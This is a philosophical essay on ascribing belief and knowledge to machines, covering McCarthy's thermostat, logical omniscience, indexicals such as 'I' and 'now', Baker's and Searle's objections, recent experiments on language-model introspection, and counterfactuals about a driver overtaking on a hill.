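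A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on when its thermometer reads below 19, turns it off above 21, and leaves it as it is in between. McCarthy ascribes to it the belief "The room is too cold" in the low range, "The room is too hot" in the high range and "The room is OK" in the middle, along with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

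Belief and formal knowledge differ even in a thermostat. Suppose "too cold" means below 19 degrees and the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree. When it reads 18.8, the room could be as warm as 19.3, so the thermostat believes that the room is too cold but doesn't know it. It does know that the room is below 20.

An observer could define the predicate B to give the thermostat any beliefs he liked, so McCarthy needed standards for judging the whole predicate. He wanted a machine's beliefs to include some of the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, to change in a reasonable way, for example through observation, and to be as consistent as possible. They should also help to explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two predicates explained the same behaviour, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, which is why a stone has none. No comparable standards limit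 the observer's choice of possible states, so the warm rock counts as knowing about the sun under the formal definition.

McCarthy had once set a higher standard. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), he and Hayes asked whether a machine's supposed beliefs are consistent and correct, and whether it reasons, observes and acts on its beliefs. If the answers were all yes, they would feel "fully entitled" to speak of belief. A thermostat fails that test because it doesn't reason, although they didn't say that a machine had to pass it. In 1979 McCarthy ascribed beliefs to the thermostat anyway, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

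Ascribing these beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate by McCarthy's standard, because from "it believes the room is too cold" we can infer its state and what it will do next, just as we could with a person. The ascription is less clearly useful, and McCarthy grants that the benefit is modest for a single thermostat. The benefit is greater for thermostats in general, because they can measure temperature by quite different mechanisms and still have the same three beliefs.

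Ascribing beliefs to a machine helps most when repairing it. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Both guesses were still sensible things to check, and he could state them without knowing how either device worked. He would also say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after somebody has cut its wires to the furnace, because the repairer can then see that the wires need replacing and the thermometer doesn't.

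Talk of belief can be useful even to someone who has a program's complete listing. McCarthy notes that such a person usually can't observe the program's present state, and that simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. The programmer probably also had something like beliefs and goals in mind when he wrote the program.

Some critics thought that only a full human mind could have beliefs. McCarthy replied that a theory of belief is clearer and more uniform if it includes the simple cases, as arithmetic includes the number 1. This is a good reason for a theorist to start with thermostats, but it doesn't show that their states are simple cases of belief. Donald Davidson gave a better version of the objection in "Thought and Talk" (1975). He argued that a belief's content depends on its place among many other beliefs. Somebody who believes that a room is too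 cold normally also believes that rooms have walls and that heaters warm them. A thermostat has none of these other beliefs, so it is unclear why its state is about the *room* rather than the air around the thermometer or the metal inside it.

McCarthy concedes part of this. He says the thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy and Hayes had also agreed that a single statement of belief means nothing by itself and that the system has to be judged as a whole. The remaining disagreement is about how big the system must be. McCarthy accepts three beliefs, while Davidson would want a great many. This matters little to a designer as long as everyone remembers how few conclusions follow from the thermostat's beliefs. It matters more if somebody argues from "the thermostat has beliefs"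 to a claim about minds.

### Knowing every consequence

If an agent knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, then both are true in every state that shares its local state. So *q* is true in all those states too, and the agent knows *q*. It also knows every truth of logic. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Moore and Israel (1986), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, report that many people find the idealisation "egregiously inappropriate". Haas gives the example of a mathematics teacher whose students believe the Axiom of Choice. The axiom entails that every set can be well-ordered, meaning ordered so that every non-empty subset has a first member. A teacher who relied on the possible-states account would conclude that the students already believed this and skip the proof.

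The problem is worst in cryptography. A spy intercepts an encrypted message and has the public key that the sender used. The encrypted text and the key together determine the original message, so the original message is the same in every state in which the spy has both. The definition therefore implies that the spy knows the original message, and that encryption never works.

This definition gives an upper limit on what an agent could work out, as the sight-distance calculation did for what a driver could see. For some purposes, that limit is exactly what an observer needs. Halpern and Moses use the version that attributes the most knowledge, based on complete histories, to prove that certain tasks are impossible. If a computer couldn't do a task even with all that knowledge, it can't do it at all. Similarly, if the radar doesn't know from a reading of 75 that a car is above 74, no better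 software will get that fact out of the reading.

An observer who wants to predict what the agent will actually do needs something narrower. Suppose a robot policeman has stored that a car took 4 seconds to cover 440 feet. Its speed was 75 mph, and the robot is supposed to know this even if it has never done the division. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of avoiding that result:

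- The observer lists the sentences that the agent knows. The robot knows that the speed was 75 mph only if that sentence is on its list.
- The agent must be aware of a sentence as well as have it true in all the relevant states. A robot that has no notion of miles per hour doesn't know the speed.
- The agent has an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to a sentence, and knows those that get a "yes". The robot knows the speed if its algorithm can do the division.
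- The agent may treat impossible worlds as possible. The robot doesn't know the speed if it hasn't ruled out a world where a car covers 440 feet in 4 seconds at 60 mph.

Each of these can represent an agent that knows any finite list of sentences and nothing else, at least if the agent doesn't have to consider any ordinary state possible. But Halpern and Pucella show that because of this flexibility, none of the four in its most general form supports any general law about knowledge, not even that what an agent knows is true. Modellers have to add restrictions to restore the laws they want.

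The choice then depends on why the agent's knowledge is limited. Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept, and an algorithm suits one that has the concepts but not the time or the method. An example of the second is the spy in Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard model, who can take messages apart and decrypt them if he has the right key, but can't break the code. A bare list of sentences is less helpful, because the observer has to find out what the agent knows before writing the list. Haas avoids this problem by taking the list from the sentences stored in the robot's memory. He also says that what people infer depends on what they are trying to find out, so a program that predicts them has to consider their problems as well as their beliefs.

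Models with impossible worlds handle probability better than models based on awareness, though they look like the strangest repair. The number 8051 is 83 × 97, so "8051 is prime" is false in every ordinary state and has probability 0 in a model based on awareness. Someone who hasn't tried dividing 8051 might sensibly give it some chance of being prime, and a model with impossible worlds allows for this.

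McCarthy's standard was looser than any of these. He asked only that a machine's beliefs include "sufficiently 'obvious' consequences" of some of its other beliefs, much as his 1959 program was meant to draw immediate conclusions. He didn't define "obvious", so he described what a repair should achieve but didn't supply one.

### General vagueness and exact programs

McCarthy left the word undefined partly on principle. He thought his standards for belief could become somewhat more precise but should "still remain rather vague". In his view, a concept like belief has meaning only within a theory, which may be only approximately true, and nobody can define the concept more precisely than the theory permits. The simple model of the radar is such a theory. It gives a definite answer to whether the radar knows that a car is above 70, as long as there is one car in the beam.

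Everyday uses of "know" support him. In an example from Haas, you and John are lost in a strange city. John asks whether you know where you are, and you say no. You then telephone Mary for directions, and she asks whether you know where John is. "Yes, he's right here," you say, and hand him the phone. Both answers are right, because John wanted to get back to the hotel and Mary wanted to talk to John. A definition that settled whether you knew where John was, regardless of why someone asked, would make one of your answers wrong.

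Vague standards would do harm if they allowed two completely different sets of beliefs for the same machine. McCarthy didn't expect this to happen with systems of practical interest. He argued that if it could, we would already have noticed unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs we ascribe to our acquaintances. He had the same confidence about cryptograms, and he had no proof in either case.

Each program still needs an exact notion of belief or knowledge, and McCarthy thought designers would have to build one in. A robot policeman could have the rule that its radar knows a car is going over 70 when the reading is above 72 and the camera shows only one vehicle in the beam. The robot can use that rule to decide whether to give a ticket, and it doesn't need another rule for thermostats with cut wires.

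## What "I", "now" and introspection add

Suppose the robot policeman is Unit 7, and the police station sends all its robots the message "Unit 7's radar is faulty." The robot stores this sentence, which is true and refers to the right radar. But if nothing connects the name "Unit 7" to the robot itself, it will keep trusting its radar and giving out tickets. It lacks the belief "*my* radar is faulty", and an outside description made up only of sentences like the station's would not distinguish that belief from the one the robot has.

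That is a complaint about words such as "my". Other critics of the third-person view have made claims about minds, saying that a machine has no point of view of its own or that mental states exist only for whoever has them. A further question is whether a system can find out things about itself that an equally well-informed observer can't. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

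### The shopper with the torn sack

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail got thicker with every trip. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch.

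Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and rearranged the sack because he came to believe "I am making a mess." The word "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls it essential because replacing it spoils the explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again. A longer description doesn't help, because it could be wrong about him even when "I am making a mess" is true. For example, he might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket.

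He also imagines seeing himself in mirrors at the ends of the counter and taking the reflection for another shopper. He now believes that the man in the mirror, who is in fact himself, is making a mess, and he keeps walking. This belief passes McCarthy's two tests for debugging a robot, because it is true and refers to the right object.

"Now" and "here" cause the same problem. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may still be sitting in his office at noon. He gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Two lost campers could agree on which sentences in their guidebook are true and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

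David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, pushed the point as far as it will go. Two gods live in the same world and know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. There are no more propositions for them to learn, yet they are ignorant of something, so Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions. (One might expect a god to notice what he is throwing. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so can't tell where they are seeing it from.)

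Perry separates the state a believer is in from what he believes. Two shoppers who both think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which is why they both stop, but each has a belief about a different person, so one may be right and the other wrong. Lewis instead treats every belief as ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. The god who finds out who he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, a property his neighbour lacks.

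Some philosophers doubt that there is anything special about "I". Perhaps "I" and "the shopper with the torn sack" are just two concepts of one man, as there were two concepts of one combination in McCarthy's example of Pat and the two safes. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can't resolve the puzzles about "I". Anybody could resolve Pat's puzzle by saying that the safes have the same combination, but the gods already have all the information that anybody could put in a book. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, also still maintained that some indexicals are essential.

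### Sentences that a robot acts on

McCarthy himself needed indexicals in his 1977 lecture, where he tests whether a theory contains enough facts for a task by imagining a robot whose inputs become sentences in a database. The robot deduces further sentences, and whenever it deduces "I should emit output X now", it emits X. The theory is inadequate if no program, however fast it ran, could reach the goal by making the deductions the theory allows.

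The robot could use "Unit 7 should emit output X at 12:00" instead of a sentence with "I" and "now" if it compared the name with a built-in serial number and the time with its clock. In McCarthy's version, the wiring determines which robot acts, because each database controls its own robot's output. The robot doesn't have to understand the word "I", and the same sentence in another robot's database would make that robot act.

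*Now*, a paper about agents that reason and act, recommends something similar in general. It puts indexicals in the interaction between reasoning and acting, whereas almost everyone else in AI who has dealt with Perry's problem has put them in the language in which the agent stores its beliefs.

Either way, stored sentences go out of date. "There is a car on the hill now" can be true at noon and false a minute later without anyone changing a word. The robot has to delete it or turn it into "There was a car on the hill at noon." McCarthy proposed a general method for such conversions in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993). He wrote ist(*c*, *p*) to mean that the sentence *p* is true in the context *c*, and gave rules for moving between contexts, including from one with a fixed time to one where the sentence has to state the time. A similar rule for speakers would connect

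ist(Unit 7's view at noon, "my radar is faulty now")

with "Unit 7's radar is faulty at noon."

The method lets a robot exchange information with others that have different views, but it doesn't tell Unit 7 which view is its own. A robot with a complete list of contexts and what is true in each is in the position of one of Lewis's gods. The rules can help it only if it is already reasoning in the right context.

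### Knowing where things are from here

In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque (1990) added the missing information to the possible states, so that each state consists of a world *w*, an agent *a* and a time *t*. The agent knows *p* if *p* is true at every (*w*′, *a*′, *t*′) such that, as far as he knows, *w*′ is the actual world, he is *a*′ and the time is *t*′. Their language has the terms **self** for the agent and **now** for the time.

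The two gods are easy to describe in this way. There is only one world, but for each god there are two states that he can't rule out:

| State | "The god who throws manna lives on the tallest mountain" | "I live on the tallest mountain" |
|---|---|---|
| (*w*, manna god, *t*) | True | True |
| (*w*, thunderbolt god, *t*) | True | False |

The first sentence is true in both states, so each god knows it. The second isn't, so neither god knows whether it is true.

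Lespérance and Levesque were mainly interested in what a robot has to know to act. Robert Moore's earlier account of ability required the agent to know objectively who it was. They argue that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for ability. Their example is a robot called ROB on a grid. It can move forward one square, turn left or right, feel what is on its own square, and pick it up.

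If a block is two squares ahead of ROB and one to the right, ROB can go forward twice, turn right, go forward once and pick it up. This works anywhere on the grid, and ROB doesn't need to know where it is or which way it is facing. If ROB is told instead that the block is at column 5, row 3, it can't act on that yet. From column 4, row 1, facing north, the same plan works, but facing east, ROB must go forward once, turn left and go forward twice. So a map helps only if ROB knows its own position and direction on it. The logic can express knowledge relative to ROB, knowledge of positions on the map, and the connection between them. Lespérance and Levesque's longer account, *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), holds that the knowledge needed for action is generally indexical.

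In *Pengi* (1987), Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. They thought that AI had overrated plans, and that people mostly decide from moment to moment what to do. The program has no explicit model of its world, yet its complex behavior looks planned. The course notes *Situated Activity* contrast its kind of representation with the usual one. A conventional program might store that block-213 is at position (427, 991) and next to bee-23. A program like Pengi uses items such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". It can then apply one rule to whichever block it is pushing, without first searching through numbered blocks for those that fit the rule.

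The drawback is that the program can't keep track of which block is which. This doesn't matter in a game where all blocks are alike. For a robot policeman, "the-car-I'm-following" is enough to stay behind a car. But if the robot loses sight of the car at a junction and picks up a similar one, the new car becomes the-car-I'm-following, and the representation stays the same. Before it gives anyone a ticket, the robot needs some way to represent that this is the same car that passed the BMW.

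In *So You Think You Exist?*, Jenann Ismael and John Pollock take a designer's view and ask which machines need indexicals. A chess program hardly needs any, since it has only one board and can manage with the difference between the present position and later ones. A robot in a predictable place could have a built-in description of itself, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", but it will go wrong as soon as something else fits the description or nothing does. A flexible robot needs a "here" as the origin from which its camera measures distances, and an "I" for its goals and for reasoning about what it can do.

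One of their designs separates these functions. The machine's electronics are in a box on the ceiling, it sees through cameras in the corners of the room, and it controls several robot hands that move around the floor on carts. Because it has no single viewpoint, it may never need to think about where it is, but it still has to find out which hands are its own. If it can sense its own movements as well as see the hands, it can learn this by noticing which hands it sees moving when it senses itself moving.

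These points barely weaken McCarthy's claim about method. An observer has to record who holds a belief, when they hold it, and how it is connected to what they do. The observer can then say that Unit 7 doesn't know that *it* is Unit 7, without being Unit 7. The table about the gods also describes from the outside what they don't know.

McCarthy's claim about representation needs a larger correction. A machine can't act only on sentences that are equally true for everyone at all times, however many knowers they describe. It also needs "I" and "now", or wiring that does the same job. McCarthy's entry leaves out the machine itself, which is the one agent the machine has to treat differently from the others.

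The social claim is partly right. The robot can use the same logic for the driver as for itself, since Lespérance and Levesque have an operator for evaluating a sentence from another agent's position. It can therefore represent the driver as knowing "I am being followed" and not just "the driver of the grey car is being followed", which matters for predicting what he will do. But a robot that described itself exactly as it described everyone else would be like Perry before he looked in his own cart. It needs a way to mark one agent on its list as itself.

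### Baker on why computers can't act

According to Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, no machine has such a dot. Her argument has three premises:

- An agent must be able to form intentions.
- Forming intentions requires a first-person perspective that can't be reduced to a third-person one.
- Machines lack that perspective.

So machines are not agents. They can't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes. The second premise rests on cases like Perry's. When Jones intends to go home, he has to connect going home with himself *as* himself, not just with somebody who is in fact Jones.

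Baker's own example is a millionaire called J. Johnson, who loses his memory and works on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy but not that J. Johnson is. Since either belief can occur without the other, a report of his beliefs needs the phrase "he himself". She claims that no report about a computer needs such a phrase. For a computer called Q, "Q believes that it is in state S" is equivalent to "Q believes that Q is in state S", or to some other sentence that names or describes Q.

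She offers two main arguments for the third premise. One is that no rule leads from facts about a person to his first-person beliefs. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads, and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was the killer. Since programs work by rules, she concludes, nobody could program a first-person perspective. Her other argument is that a computer uses "I" as only another name, and can misuse it in a way that a self-conscious person can't. A computer, Q, might answer questions about itself and another computer, R, correctly in the third person, but answer as if it were R whenever it has to say "I". A woman who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose it is.

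Unit 7 is a counterexample to her claim about reports. It believes that Unit 7's radar is faulty, but not that its own is, and the two beliefs would make it do different things. To explain the tickets, an engineer has to say that the robot doesn't believe that *it itself* has a faulty radar. Programs can also handle reports of this kind about other agents. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, point out that "A knows that P" doesn't seem to imply "P" when P contains "he himself", because "he" has nobody to refer to when P stands alone. They give a reasoning program a single rule that handles all such reports.

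The argument from Oedipus proves less than it seems to. Neil Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, describes an amnesiac at an airport who hears an announcement for John Perry and stays in his seat. He learns that Perry is a philosopher of language with a white beard who has to come to gate 27A. He then notices that he himself has a white beard, is thinking about the philosophy of language and is sitting at gate 27A. After enough coincidences, he concludes that he is John Perry. A program could compare a file about Perry with a file about itself in the same way. Baker would object, correctly, that the amnesiac needed some first-person beliefs to begin with. But nobody has to derive the first ones from a rule, because they can come from the way the body or the machine is built. A pain in the shoulder tells a person about his own shoulder even if he has no idea of himself. A cat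 knows how far the mouse is from *her*, since otherwise she wouldn't know how far to pounce.

On Perry's account, which Van Leeuwen quotes, this becomes a notion of oneself when it stores what someone learns in ways that normally inform him about himself, and prompts actions that normally affect himself. Because the account defines the notion by what it does, an observer can check whether a machine has one. The computer Q would fail, because its sentences with "I" are not connected to its sensors or its actions in the right way. But that is a fault in Q, and small children make a similar mistake when they say "you" but mean "I". If an internal "I" in Unit 7 always leads to Unit 7's own brakes, it can't stand for R by mistake.

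Baker is right that when a machine prints the word "I", this is no better evidence of a first-person perspective than printing "pain" is evidence of feeling. The point is stronger for language models, because they learned to use "I" from text in which it nearly always refers to someone else.

She could also reply that Perry's account only describes what a perspective does, and that a machine could do all of it without having one. She says that nobody can list observable conditions that would be enough for having a perspective, any more than for having a mind. But then her evidence about how computers use "I" can't show that they lack a perspective either. Ismael and Pollock, at the other extreme, think that the robot's reasoning would work just as well if its "I" referred to nothing, and they suspect that ours refers to nothing too. A designer can decide that the "I" in Unit 7 refers to Unit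 7, because Unit 7 is the machine whose radar he repairs when it stores "my radar is faulty".

### Searle on what minds are

Searle's objection would remain even if machines used "I" perfectly. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he holds that consciousness is essentially subjective and that everything mental is essentially connected with it. A pain, for example, exists only as something someone feels. He therefore says that mental things have a "first-person ontology", meaning that they exist only from the point of view of whoever has them.

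He also holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. Even when I am not thinking of my childhood home, I remember what it looked like, because I could call it to mind. On this view, the stored sentences in Unit 7 would be beliefs only if the robot could be conscious of them. Otherwise people are only talking as if it had beliefs.

Dennett (1993), in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, tests this on a spider. Suppose neurophysiologists find one state of its nervous system that varies with where the fly is in the web, another that varies with the best route to it, and a third that varies with the second-best route. On Searle's view, whether these states really represent anything depends on whether spiders are conscious, and he admits that he has no idea whether fleas or snails are. The neurophysiologists could predict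 the spider's path equally well whether or not it is conscious.

In Searle's main thought experiment, doctors gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. The patient's experience might continue as before. Or he might find it shrinking while his behaviour stays normal, so that he hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me" when he has gone blind. Or his experience may continue while his body becomes paralysed. Searle asks readers to imagine each case from the patient's point of view, and concludes that behaviour and consciousness can each occur without the other.

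Searle infers from the shrinking case that the chips failed to produce consciousness. Dennett objects that they might have produced a new consciousness, which now speaks with the patient's voice and has his memories, while the old one fades. Neither the patient, from the inside, nor the doctors, from the outside, could tell whether this had happened. So Searle can't use the first-person point of view to settle whether the chips produced consciousness.

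That is a good objection to the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that an observer could describe experience completely. Dennett thinks an observer could. He accepts that the third-person point of view is the best way to study the mind, and he expects the subjectivity that seems irreducible to disappear under analysis. McCarthy doesn't need to win this dispute. If Searle is right, a designer can go back to saying that his robot "pseudo-knows" the speed of a car and still build it the same way. But he can't conclude from a complete account of the robot's information that it does, or doesn't, experience anything.

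### Asking language models about themselves

In his notes for the discussion with Searle, McCarthy counts the use of introspection as an advantage of his approach. A researcher who watches his own thinking may come to suspect that he gets a certain result by a certain process. He can then test this hypothesis from outside by programming the process, seeing whether it works, and checking whether its limitations match a person's.

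This leaves open whether a system has privileged access, that is, whether it can learn something about itself that an equally informed observer can't. Researchers have tried to test this on language models. The experiments need to compare a model's answers with an observer's, because the model might work out a correct answer about itself from general knowledge, as an observer could.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. They also trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on kinds of task that it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's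 behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour. But the method failed on more complex tasks.

GPT-4o may have done worse simply because it is a different model, with different habits. Song, Hu and Mahowald removed much of this difference in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's knowledge is easy to measure here, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They also asked each model directly which was better. If a model were introspecting, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. They found no evidence of this, although the models did well on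 the tasks themselves. This doesn't contradict the result of Binder and colleagues, who had trained their models to predict themselves.

In another 2025 paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues defined introspection as learning about one's internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their example was temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Models could sometimes tell whether their temperature was high or low, but they seemed to infer it from the text they had written, which a third party could also read. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request was inclined to report a high temperature whatever the setting.

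Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out this sort of inference in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first found the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, for instance by comparing a model's activity on text in capital letters and on ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the activity of one of Anthropic's Claude models while asking whether it noticed an "injected thought". The model had to answer before the concept appeared in anything it wrote. At the best layer and strength for the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injection might just have made the model more inclined to say yes, so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The injection didn't change those answers in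 the same way.

Lindsey could also mislead the model about itself. When he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into its reply and asked whether it had meant to write the word, it usually said that this was an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. So the model was apparently using its earlier internal state as well as the text. It was still wrong about what had happened, because only Lindsey knew that he had added the pattern.

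The effect is real but fragile. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example by offering a choice of concepts. The model could classify the strength of the injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald reported a similar result for large open models, which partly guessed from how odd the prompt seemed and partly detected a disturbance directly. But direct detection gave them little information about the content of the injected thought, and when they guessed wrong they tended to name common, concrete things such as apples.

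*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar and colleagues, traced how the detection works in open models. Some features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". This mechanism appears only in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to answer people. When the researchers removed the internal directions that lead a model to refuse requests, the model reported injections considerably more often, with few extra false alarms. The original models had information about their own state that their answers left out, and the researchers found it by examining the network from outside.

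## The driver and the policeman: who knew what

When the policeman walks up to the car, both men know that no other car came over the hill. They may still disagree about what the driver knew when he pulled out to pass the BMW. In one of the excuses that McCarthy gives him, he would have seen an oncoming car's headlights reflected on a barn at the top of the hill. Suppose that it was dark and that every car on the road had its headlights on. Suppose also that the driver takes this road home every night, so he knows whether the barn really does show headlights from the far side. (It might not, for example because a row of trees is in the way.)

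There are then four possible states, depending on whether a car was coming and whether the barn would have shown a car's headlights.

| Was a car coming? | Would the barn have shown its headlights? | What the driver saw | What he knew about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A glow | A car was coming |
| Yes | No | No glow | Nothing either way |
| No | Yes | No glow | It was clear |
| No | No | No glow | Nothing either way |

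If the barn works, a driver who sees no glow knows that the road is clear, because a car would have produced a glow. If the barn doesn't work, he sees no glow whether or not a car is coming, so even when the road is clear, he doesn't know it by the formal definition of knowledge.

Let *c* stand for "a car was coming". Let D(*p*) mean that the driver knew *p* when he pulled out, and P(*p*) that the policeman knows *p* now. No car came, so *c* is false. If the barn works, then

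D(not *c*).

If it doesn't, then

not D(*c*), not D(not *c*), and D(not D(not *c*)).

The last of these means that the driver knew that he didn't know the road was clear. He could tell that the barn was no use to him, and he had no other way of seeing over the hill. In both cases,

P(not *c*), not P(D(not *c*)), and not P(not D(not *c*)).

The policeman knows that the road was clear, but he doesn't know whether the driver knew it. Once he has heard about the barn, he can work out that the driver knew if and only if the barn works. He could test this by asking a colleague to drive up the far side of the hill at night while he watches the barn. A film of the overtaking wouldn't help, because it would show a dark barn whether or not the barn works.

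The driver knows that the policeman doesn't know whether the barn works. The driver now has both facts, so only one state is possible for him, and in that state the policeman can't tell. In ordinary terms, the driver knows that the policeman wasn't in his car and doesn't drive home this way. This is just as true if the barn is useless, so a dishonest driver can offer the same excuse as an honest one.

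### Changing one fact

The policeman's sentence about a head-on collision describes a state that never occurred, and McCarthy worked on such sentences for more than twenty years. He stated his basic idea in a June 1977 note, *Explaining Counterfactuals with Cartesian Products*. For a function *f* of three numbers, with *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3, the sentence "If *y* were 5, *f* would be 7" is true if and only if *f*(1, 5, 3) = 7. The counterfactual changes *y* and leaves *x* and *z* as they are. He called such counterfactuals Cartesian because they treat a state as a point with coordinates.

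Another of his notes, *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986), uses the distance of the point (1, 2, 3) from the origin. "If *x* were 7, the distance would be 20" is false, because the distance would be √(7² + 2² + 3²) = √62, or about 7.9. McCarthy didn't expect every counterfactual to get a clear truth value. His example of a doubtful one is a sentence about how far a point P would be from the origin if it were 5 away from (2, 2, 2). The sentence gives the answer as 10. Many points lie 5 away from (2, 2, 2), and it isn't clear which of them P would move to. (He was unlucky with the numbers. None of those points is more than about 8.5 from the origin, so the sentence is false whichever one we choose. With 6 instead of 10, his example works.)

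On the hill, the coordinates are whether a car is coming, whether the barn works and whether the driver overtakes. A collision happens if a car is coming and the driver overtakes. The actual state is (no, yes, yes) if the barn works and (no, no, yes) if it doesn't. Changing the first coordinate to "yes" produces a collision in both cases. On this reading, the policeman can therefore be sure that his counterfactual is true without knowing anything about the barn.

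The best-known theory of counterfactuals at the time came from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Under their theory, roughly, a counterfactual is true if its second part is true in the closest possible world where its first part is true. McCarthy complained that this gave a program no way to find the closest world. In *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man* (1990), he treated his own idea as a special case of theirs, with the distance between two worlds measured by the number of components in which they differ.

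He also made the truth of a counterfactual depend on an approximate theory of some part of the world. In the 1986 note, two ski instructors see a beginner fall. One says the beginner wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says this wouldn't have helped, but putting his weight on his downhill ski would have. They watch a videotape, and the first instructor admits he was wrong. McCarthy's explanation is that they share a theory of skiing, from which they can work out whether a skier making given movements on a given slope will fall. The theory takes the movements as an input and doesn't predict them.

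Costello and McCarthy (1999) developed this for AI in *Useful Counterfactuals*. They recommended counterfactuals as a way for reasoners to "learn from experiences that they did not quite have". They consider a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect what someone does, as the sentence about the hill can. A driver can also conclude from that sentence that passing in those conditions is unsafe, which is not itself a counterfactual.

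The Cartesian reading is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose the same driver had passed the same BMW on a straight, flat road where he could see that the other lane was empty for a mile. It would still be true that if a car had been right in front of him, and everything else had been the same, there would have been a head-on collision, but nobody would give him a ticket for that. The hill is different because of what the driver could know about the road ahead, which the policeman's sentence leaves out.

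### What the barn excuse denies

A driver who points to the barn accepts that a car in his lane would have hit him, but denies that he would have been in that lane. If a car had been coming, he would have seen its headlights on the barn and stayed behind the BMW. He treats his overtaking as the result of a rule, "overtake only if the barn is dark", and wants the policeman to hold the rule fixed instead of the overtaking.

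| If a car had been coming | The barn works | The barn doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the overtaking fixed | Collision | Collision |
| Holding the driver's rule fixed | No collision | Collision |

If the driver really follows this rule, then on his reading the policeman's counterfactual is true exactly when the driver did not know that the road was clear.

McCarthy's way of measuring closeness doesn't settle which reading is right. Suppose the barn works, and we list the components as car, barn, glow and overtaking. The actual state is (no, yes, no, yes). Adding a car also adds a glow, so a state in which the driver overtakes anyway differs in two components, and one in which he stays back differs in three. The closest state with a car therefore contains a collision. But if we list the car, the barn and the driver's rule, and work out the glow and the overtaking from those, only one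 component has to change and there is no collision. McCarthy had remarked in 1977 that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the coordinate system, and here the choice of coordinates decides whether the policeman is right.

McCarthy's theory of skiing leaves out how the skier decides what to do, just as the policeman leaves out how the driver decides. McCarthy also wanted a robot that is considering its options to treat its own outputs as free variables and ignore how it chooses between them. This is sensible for a robot that hasn't decided yet, since it needs to know what would happen if it overtook. It is less suitable for judging someone afterwards, when how he decided may be the issue.

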